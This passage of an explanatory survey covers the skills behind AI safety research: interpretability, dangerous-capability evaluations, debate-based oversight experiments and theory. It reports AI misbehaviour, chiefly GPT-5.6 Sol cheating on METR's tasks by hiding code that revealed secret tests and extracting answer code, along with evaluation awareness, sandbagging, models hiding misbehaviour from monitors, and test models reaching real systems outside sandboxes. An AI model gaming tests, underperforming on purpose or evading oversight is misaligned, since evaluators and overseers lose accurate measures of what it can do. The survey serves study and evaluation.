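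Researchers also use model organisms more, because they know what flaw was planted and can check whether a technique finds it. Building them takes skill in fine-tuning and in writing training data. A common method is to train a model on invented documents that present a false claim as fact, so that it comes to treat the claim as true. The DeepMind team welcomes organisms built to study one specific property, but warns that they are so artificial that researchers may end up studying their quirks. It holds such projects to a higher standard than work on naturally occurring behaviour.

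The MATS research streams for summer 2026 reflect the same priorities. Nanda offered projects that use whatever tool suits the problem, from model internals to careful edits of the chain of thought. Arthur Conmy's stream was about testing interpretability techniques against baselines on safety problems. He called fast execution highly important, explaining that he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach speed from scratch.

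Lindsey's team is guided more by curiosity. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and his group of five tends to explore a question until it finds something interesting. The DeepMind team thinks this works partly because the group has excellent research taste and is among the first to see inside each new Anthropic model. Most newcomers have neither advantage, so the DeepMind team advises them to limit the time they spend exploring.

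### The case for full understanding

Other researchers still want to reverse-engineer whole networks. The best recent statement of their case is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published in December 2025 as a personal view. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. The essay also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail, which matters if future systems differ greatly from today's.

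The evidence for progress comes from the OpenAI team's work on sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and the analysis didn't cover the MLPs. The OpenAI researchers trained new models with most connections removed, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

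They also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the pre-training data and checking that the behaviour remained. The test would have been easier to pass with an average over the task's own prompts, because that average still contains information about the task. This is not an exact comparison with the 2022 work, since the new models were designed to be easy to interpret. According to the essay, every existing technique also scores zero on the strictest tests available.

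This work demands more of the older skills. Researchers have to train unusual models from scratch, define what counts as a faithful explanation, and keep tightening that definition. Some directions the essay recommends lead into mathematical theories of how networks learn. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that wants a theoretically grounded way of explaining networks, asked applicants to its summer 2026 stream at MATS for a strong mathematical background. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as producing causal and falsifiable explanations of networks. Nanda's definition includes any attempt to understand a model through its internals. By either definition, steering Sonnet 4.5 applied interpretability skills but was not itself interpretability, and the DeepMind team agrees.

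The two camps also disagree about whether proxy tasks reward understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and the results must then beat baselines that don't require it, so the projects that continue are those that improved a score, whether or not anyone understood more. On this view, a newcomer who trains only on proxy tasks may never learn to explain a mechanism. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for instance by requiring researchers to predict correctly what an intervention will do.

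A commenter on the OpenAI essay doubted that full understanding is possible, arguing that to be certain of any answer about a network, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere in it, which means mastering all its detail. The commenter asked what still separates researchers who settle for less from the pragmatists. Another reader replied that pragmatic methods often depend on a signal that models could learn to hide once developers act on it, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Nobody has yet tested that claim on a model trying to hide something from a full reverse-engineering effort, because no such effort has succeeded on a large model.

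Companies' stated goals are only a rough guide to the work. Anthropic's March advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026) says the team's purpose is to reverse-engineer trained models, and calls mechanistic understanding the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. Lindsey's steering work was also done at Anthropic. An undated advert for an infrastructure engineer says the company's interpretability team both studies models and applies its best techniques to keep them safe. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the tools to make the most capable systems understandable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that being true.

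An older Anthropic advert, also titled *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, is more specific about skills. Anthropic wanted significant software engineering experience, but on interpretability itself it asked only for a wish to learn more. Anthropic seems, at least then, to have been more willing to teach interpretability than software engineering.

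## What do model evaluation and elicitation require?

Evaluators often work to a deadline because a company or government wants the answer before a model is released, whereas interpretability researchers can usually decide when they have finished with a question. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models would deceive their overseers, has advertised for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. Evaluators need the shared empirical skills, but they spend more of their time designing tests, building software to run them safely and reading long records of what a model did.

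### From a threat to a set of tasks

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network and steal its data without human help. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual approach. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, identify weaker abilities that would appear first, design tasks that stand in for those abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer should stop until it has taken sufficient precautions.

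The first skill is threat modelling, which means tracing the steps an attacker would need and finding the hard ones. This takes domain knowledge. If the hardest step for real intruders is staying unnoticed, testing a model on an unmonitored network won't reveal much about the threat. The approach also assumes that models gain the weaker abilities well before the dangerous one. If a model acquired both between two rounds of testing, evaluators wouldn't catch it in time.

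Next, they need tasks. The cyber team at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, builds realistic simulated networks called cyber ranges, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest* page for recruits. It also uses "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The puzzles are easier to score than the ranges but less like a real attack. Few people know both hacking and machine learning well, and the institute's *Cyber Security researcher* advert describes a team that combines specialists in each with two kinds of engineer.

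A good task designer also knows what a convenient task leaves out. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, acknowledged in its guide to testing autonomy that its tasks measured something like the general ability to do engineering and research at a professional level. It wanted tasks with clearer links to the steps in specific threats.

Even a written quiz can be hard to design. Software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but the AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* explains that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of a model's abilities. Open-ended questions have many valid answers, so evaluators have to write marking criteria that an automatic grader can apply to answers they didn't expect.

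### Building a test that stays contained

The environment is everything the model can see and use during a test, and the scorer is the code that determines whether the model passed. A scorer can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Evaluators can check for both errors by solving the task in several ways and then trying to pass without solving it. Many teams build on Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source software for running repeatable tests and logging them in detail.

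Models in these tests often write and run their own code, and in cyber tests they are meant to attack simulated targets. Evaluators therefore run them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. In 2026, some misconfigured tests let models reach real systems outside the sandbox. An unintended internet connection could be enough to cause this, especially if a simulated target has the same address as a real one. Evaluation work now includes securing the test infrastructure, which requires skills that many machine-learning researchers have never needed.

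Employers recruit specialists to build and run evaluation infrastructure. METR (2026) required at least eight years of professional experience for a cloud infrastructure engineer, who manages thousands of containers (isolated software environments) running at once, enforces network restrictions and controls access. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advert covers work on Inspect's sandboxes and lists cybersecurity expertise as desirable. The institute says every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build much of this infrastructure from scratch, including ways to run untrusted code and audit calls to models. It has published its own methods as an engineering playbook.

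A tester also has to protect the confidential information developers share with it. METR says in its advert for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* that its mission depends on the trust of AI companies, governments and the public. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* advert describes a newer kind of work, in which METR researchers go inside AI companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their own agents.

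### How hard should evaluators try?

A model may score low on a task it can do because it misread the instructions, a tool crashed or it refused to take part. If a developer treats that score as the limit of the model's ability, users may later find a better way to use the model and do things the developer didn't plan for. This is why the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities.

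The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a model solves a hard task 20 per cent of the time. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The right number of attempts to give a model depends on the threat. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can keep trying, while someone who would be caught after one failure can't. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends allowing many attempts or using a weaker substitute such as best-of-n, in which the model gives several answers and the evaluators use the best one. It also recommends giving outside testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

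According to a correction to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked elicitation techniques as simple as best-of-n or asking the model to reason step by step, though it believed the omission made little difference. The checklist treats further training on similar tasks as a bonus, but one reader argued that it is a key part of adequate testing because researchers have long used it to find the most a general model can do on a specific task.

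Most of the work is studying failures. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. For example, a failure is spurious if the model finds the right answer but saves it in the wrong folder. METR also tells evaluators to use the best-performing combination of model and scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and returns their results. Evaluators need patience for debugging and a feel for how models behave, which mostly comes from using many of them.

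Evaluators can't prove that no better method exists, so they have to judge when to stop. Stopping is reasonable when most of the remaining failures look like real limits of the model, new fixes barely raise the score, and different approaches reach about the same level. Evaluators can also forecast the score from smaller models, as the checklist recommends, and keep trying if the result is far below the forecast. METR hoped that its protocol would take a small, experienced team about a month, but warned that it was still labour-intensive. Because some ability may remain hidden, developers need a safety margin so that they act before the measured score reaches the dangerous level.

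Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes 20 particular tasks, they may have tailored the prompt to those tasks. They should therefore develop their methods on one set of tasks and report results on another.

### How do people do on the same tasks?

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are for people. For its main measure, METR times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would need, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten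 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

Obtaining human baselines requires some fieldwork skills. Evaluators have to recruit people with the right expertise, give them the same instructions and tools as the model, and check how they spent their time. If someone spends three of five hours installing software, the task will look harder than it is, and any model that solves it will look more capable than it is. If evaluators time only the people who finish, the task will look too easy because they leave out those who would have taken longest.

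An older advert from METR asked researchers to validate evaluations by analysing the performance of these human "baseliners". Another METR role involves closely reviewing people's work, including video recordings of software developers from a randomised trial.

Baselines also need maintenance. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks and the definitions of 40, with some overlap. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which is still small for measuring the strongest models.

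### What does a score of 60 per cent mean?

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 independent tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample of all the tasks that evaluators could have set. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points, so it runs from 53 to 67 per cent. A second model that scores 66 per cent is therefore not clearly better. If the two models were tested on separate sets of 200 tasks, the interval for the difference would be 6 points plus or minus 9, which includes zero.

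Related tasks widen the interval. Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 groups of five, with each group built around one piece of software. A model that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the others, so the test provides less information than 200 unrelated tasks would. With equal groups of size *m* and a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.5, the factor is √3, and the interval becomes 12 points either way. Miller found that correcting for groups roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions about 588 passages.

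Evaluators can narrow the interval for the difference by giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Suppose both models solve 114 tasks, only the first solves another 6, and only the rival solves another 18. The scores are still 60 and 66 per cent. Score each task as 1 if only the rival solved it, −1 if only the first model did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.06, and its standard error is

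√((24/200 − 0.06²)/200) ≈ 0.024

The interval is now 6 points plus or minus 5, which excludes zero, so the rival is probably better on tasks like these. But pairing narrows the interval only to the extent that the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the first model had solved 18 tasks that the rival failed, and the rival had solved 30 that the first model failed, the scores would be the same but the interval would be plus or minus 7, and the comparison would still be unclear.

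Evaluators should calculate how many questions they need before they build the test. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions. When more questions aren't available, asking each one several times can help. In his example with 198 questions, asking each ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against making the model's answers less random just to get a steadier score, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the error.

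### Eleven hours or more than 270?

Error bars don't help if the scorer has recorded the wrong thing. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software task suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

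| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same data. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The choice also affects the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

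METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a careless instruction can affect the result.

Evaluators have to read a model's transcripts, the records of its reasoning, actions and results, to find out what it did. Even with METR's fairly clear definition of cheating, they must judge whether an unexpected solution is clever or forbidden. Any cheating they miss counts as success and inflates even the lowest estimate. They can use another model to flag suspicious runs, but they also need to read some of the unflagged ones to learn how much it misses.

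Employers treat transcript analysis as a central skill. In the Apollo Research *Research Scientist/Engineer* role, evaluators scan thousands of transcripts for new patterns of behaviour. The AI Security Institute also generates thousands of transcripts, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) uses them to check the quality of the evaluations themselves. The institute's cyber team lists checking whether apparent cheating is real as part of its day-to-day work.

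### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its results won't predict how it behaves in use. It could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. The AI Security Institute warns in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for the Model Transparency team that governments and developers could no longer rely on their safety claims if models did these things.

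Evaluators first need to design tests that the model is unlikely to recognise as tests. Placeholder names, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave can all be cues. Evaluators can make the setting more realistic, for instance by using real code and adding irrelevant material. They can also run two versions that differ only in one suspected cue. If the model misbehaves less often when the cue is present, the original test probably understated how often it misbehaves. If there is no difference, the original test may still be flawed, because the model may have recognised both versions.

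Evaluators can also look for awareness in the model's reasoning, or suppress it in the activations, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Model Transparency team uses probes and sparse autoencoders, and lists experience with such methods as useful but not essential for research scientists.

METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. It found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. If later models showed far less cheating, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to hide it. METR adds that the usual tests before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because finding out would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

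### Writing for people who have to decide

An official deciding whether a model needs more safeguards may not know what a time horizon is, so evaluators have to explain what the number means for the decision. METR said it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, even though it couldn't give a reliable horizon. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. A range that wide can still support a firm conclusion if both ends would lead to the same decision.

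The report should also disclose the conditions of the test. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to its *Careers* page, METR has contributed to shared standards for evaluation methods.

The role descriptions differ on how much of this one person must do. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advert requires strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts. Research taste, project management and strong writing are only bonuses, although the job involves writing for regulators. Apollo Research requires Python, data analysis and clear writing for both technical and non-technical readers. The AI Security Institute's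 Model Transparency team requires its scientists to have research taste and to find flaws in other people's safety claims, while its engineers must instead be able to build reliable systems. Both must be able to supervise AI agents and check their work.

Apollo Research's technical interviews closely resemble the job's tasks and don't include general coding puzzles. Apollo suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of AI agents in Inspect. METR often ends its selection process with a paid trial of about two days in its office.

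Evaluators' research questions are also changing. METR's time-horizon suite is close to the limit of what it can measure, so METR is building a new one. It has also begun to measure what models tend to do and how easily overseers can monitor them. METR's 2026 advert for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff*, listed its work on measuring capabilities as "currently paused".

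## Why does scalable oversight research need experiments on people?

Evaluators time people on a task to learn how hard it is. Scalable oversight researchers often study the people themselves, because many proposed methods end with a person deciding which answer to believe. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, human judges might favour whichever side sounds more confident. Training models to win would then make them sound confident, whether or not they tell the truth.

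Debate relies on the hypothesis that the best way to win is to give a true and useful answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that whether this holds depends partly on the judge. Debate can help judges reach better answers if they drop a bias once a debater points it out. But if they welcome any evidence for what they already think, they will reward debaters for supplying it, and debate will make the bias worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this only an intuition. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people are on, and a background in machine learning doesn't teach researchers how to find out. Irving and Askell therefore wanted psychologists and other social scientists to join the field, and OpenAI, where they both worked, invited social scientists to apply for jobs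 in its notice about the paper, which has the same title.

Models couldn't hold a debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and judges. Models can now play the debaters, and researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker model.

### What does a stand-in judge save and lose?

Many oversight experiments use a version of "sandwiching". As *FindTheFlaws* (2025) explains, researchers choose a model that does better on a task than unaided non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then do the task with the model's help, and the researchers check their answers against the experts'. If a weaker model replaces the non-experts, researchers can run the whole study on a computer.

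Using models instead of people as judges saves a great deal of time and money. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. A team that finds a mistake in its instructions can rerun the model judges the same day, but it would have to recruit new human judges because the old ones have already read the arguments.

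But a model judge may be able to answer the question without help. In that study, the commercial models got at least 84 per cent of the questions right before reading any arguments, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that the order and length of the arguments strongly influenced model judges. Correcting for these biases would not tell researchers much about whether a person will give up a cherished belief. A thousand verdicts from one model also resemble one person's verdicts on a thousand questions, so they reveal little about how judgements vary between people.

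Researchers can write a belief into a model's prompt, but the model may not behave like a person who holds that belief. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false general beliefs, it chose the right answer 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. The model may have found the false side more convincing, or it may just have been following its instructions.

### From unread stories to real opinions

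Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

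Nineteen people took part in 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which is no detectable difference. This result may be due more to GPT-4 than to debate itself, because GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence and at lying.

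Khan and colleagues used stronger model debaters on the same kind of question. People were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated highest. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. They caution that these results depend on verified quotations, because a lying debater could otherwise invent a different story.

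Real supervisors often have opinions about what they judge, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about the plot of an obscure story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) therefore tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, with a larger benefit for people with mainstream views. Consultancy also increased the confidence of mainstream judges who started out wrong and stayed wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people helped by an AI system known to be usually but not always right. It concludes that it is hard to give such people useful help.

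Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

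This result is encouraging, but a significant gain in one group and none in the other doesn't by itself show that debate works better than consultancy. The debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so judges who just guessed again would have improved on average. The two groups finished 9 points apart, and with about 100 people in each condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

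### Choosing, training and paying judges

The choice of judges determines whom the results describe. Carro and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and accepted native English speakers with a 95 per cent approval rate. Their results are a rough guide to what untrained members of the public can do. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, so their 88 per cent describes selected and practised judges.

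Khan and colleagues selected judges by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Selecting those with the most right answers would have relied on information that nobody has in real oversight, where the right answer is unknown. Irving and Askell hoped that research could find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat professionals, but they warned that any filter could introduce its own bias.

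Judges also need a reason to report what they really believe. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Suppose a judge is 80 per cent sure. If they report 80 per cent, their expected score before the penalty for extra rounds is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72. If they exaggerate and report 95 per cent, it falls to about −0.92, because being confidently wrong costs so much. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy. The penalty for extra rounds discourages judges from dragging out the debate until they have seen most of the story. Judges received hourly pay whatever they scored, and competed on a leaderboard.

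The scores also showed, as accuracy did not, that judges in human consultancies would have scored better on average by giving each answer 50 per cent at the start and stopping there. That would have scored −1, whereas they averaged −1.24. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Randomisation makes it unlikely that the groups differ in ways that affect the result. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June 2023, about four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. Some of the 10-point gap could therefore reflect who took part or how practised they were, although the researchers partly checked for this.

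In a much stricter experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. The trial isn't about oversight, but it needed the same skills. An independent statistician used public random numbers from a time fixed in advance to assign 153 people to either the internet alone or the internet plus models.

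The people who measured the results didn't know who had used a model, because two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before the assessment. This practice, called blinding, stops assessors' expectations from affecting the scores. The novices did know whether they had a model.

In a debate study, the judge must not be able to spot the liar by a sign that an AI debater wouldn't give. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. A judge can ruin it by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so their software hid both speeches from the judge until both were finished.

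Order can also affect the results. Khan and colleagues randomised which answer appeared first and which debater defended it. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work suggested that the second speaker had an advantage. The order of conditions matters too. If everyone did consultancy in the first week and debate in the second, practice alone could make debate look better. Researchers can vary the order between people, or give each person only one condition, as Carro and colleagues did. Using one condition per person rules out practice effects but requires more people, since researchers can't compare the same person under both conditions.

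It is harder to decide whether to give judges feedback. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate to see how well people could judge once they had learned from their mistakes. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, so that judges wouldn't keep improving during the test.

### Plans and permission

Researchers who try enough analyses will eventually find a statistically significant result by chance. In 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, they should expect about one at the usual 5 per cent level. Pre-registration deals with this by recording the main outcome and analysis before the results are in. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and a full statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They later made some changes, such as lowering the standard for success in virus production, but they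 made that change while blind to the groups, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour one group.

Studies on people also need ethical approval. A university committee reviewed the experiments by Carro and colleagues, and participants gave informed consent. Debate studies raise a particular problem because they deliberately show people persuasive arguments for false claims. This hardly matters when the claim is about a science fiction story, but it does when the claim is about COVID-19. Researchers should tell participants the truth afterwards. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and had an advisory board consider whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

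### Counting people as well as judgments

A study can have far more judgments than judges. The COVID-19 study collected 448 debate sessions, but at an average of 8.8 per person they came from only about 51 people. Some people judge better than others and some questions are easier, so judgments by the same person or about the same question tend to be alike, as results on related tasks are in an evaluation. A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of similarity:

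log-odds of a correct judgment = *a* + *b* × debate + judge effect + question effect

Here "debate" is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The analyst estimates how much judges and questions vary, then checks whether *b* is still clearly above zero. Without the judge effect, one excellent judge's 47 correct answers would count as 47 independent pieces of evidence for debate.

Michael and colleagues' main test treated the sessions as independent, though they acknowledged that this wasn't strictly true and ran further checks. Hong and colleagues included an effect for each participant when they combined results from several tasks. Carro and colleagues avoided most of this dependence by showing each person only one debate, but they still had to adjust for people who discussed their answers in the same group.

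### What could a trial of 153 novices detect?

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The trial could only have detected a very large effect, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from the models.

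A power calculation shows how large. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without models, *p*₂ the rate with them, *p̄* the average of the two and *n* the number of people in each group. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary two-sided test, *p*₂ must satisfy

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = 1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*) + 0.84 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*)

The first term on the right is the smallest observed difference that would count as significant. If the true difference were only that large, the trial would miss it about half the time, so the second term adds a margin. With *p*₁ = 0.066 and *n* = 76.5, the average group size, the two sides are equal when *p*₂ is about 0.224. Both sides are then about 0.16, with the terms on the right being 0.112 and 0.047.

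Success would therefore have had to rise from 6.6 to roughly 22 per cent, or about 17 successes in the model group instead of 4. Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and lowers the figure to about 20 per cent, although the exact test they eventually used is slightly more demanding. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models doing anything from cutting success by three quarters to more than doubling it.

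The group sizes had seemed reasonable because pilot simulations led the researchers to expect success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. About 75 people per group would have given a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would take about 320 people per group, each in a laboratory for eight weeks. An experienced designer would therefore estimate the baseline carefully or choose a main outcome that more people achieve.

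Hong and colleagues also looked at more common outcomes. With models, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the step-by-step analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the models dated from mid-2025.

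By the same formula, detecting a difference between 74 and 84 per cent takes about 260 independent judgments in each condition. Michael and colleagues had 96 consultancies and 154 debates. I would be cautious about the early debate research because when a study that small finds a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the size.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Studies like these take months, and researchers who use model judges can compare many methods in that time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) provides software for this, which scores each method by how much it favours truth over deception. A model is also the right subject for the experiment if it will do the judging in practice. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate mainly as a way for a weak judge to produce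 training rewards, not as help for a person.

When a person will be the final judge, model judges are useful only to the extent that their judgments predict people's. The table compares model judges with human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy without and with consultancy | Accuracy without and with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language model (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
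| People (Carro and colleagues) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | not tested | 85% → 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Carro and colleagues) | not tested | 72% → 48% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, people and models ranked the methods in the same order, but debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points for models and 10 for people. Researchers using only model judges would have picked the right method but overestimated its advantage. In the later study, the model judges disagreed with one another.

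The different starting points explain some of this, since the accuracy of a judge who is already right 85 per cent of the time has more room to fall than to rise. But the disagreement remained when Carro and colleagues used prompts to give half the model judges true beliefs and half false ones, so that they started near 50 per cent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. A team that had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have predicted the human result fairly well, but one that had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate doesn't work. Neither team could have known which model would predict the human result without running the experiment on people.

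## What do agent foundations and other theoretical work require?

Theorists often work on questions that nobody can test yet, such as when people would be justified in trusting a system more capable than they are. Scalable oversight researchers, by contrast, can test whether debate helps by recruiting judges and holding debates. Theorists' distinctive task is formalisation, which means turning a vague question into a precise claim that someone could prove or refute.

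MATS tells applicants to its Theory track that finding the right formalisation is part of the work. It asks for mathematical maturity, enough independence to direct an open-ended project, and the ability to write clearly about abstract ideas. Mathematical maturity here means ease with some kind of formal reasoning, such as proofs, probability or dynamical systems, more than knowledge of a particular subject. Strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, philosophy and economics. MATS cares less about applicants' backgrounds than about whether they have done hard formal work, ideally with a written example it can read.

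### Can an agent trust itself?

Abram Demski, a mentor in the track, studies when one agent can trust another. He begins with what should be the simplest case, an agent that trusts itself.

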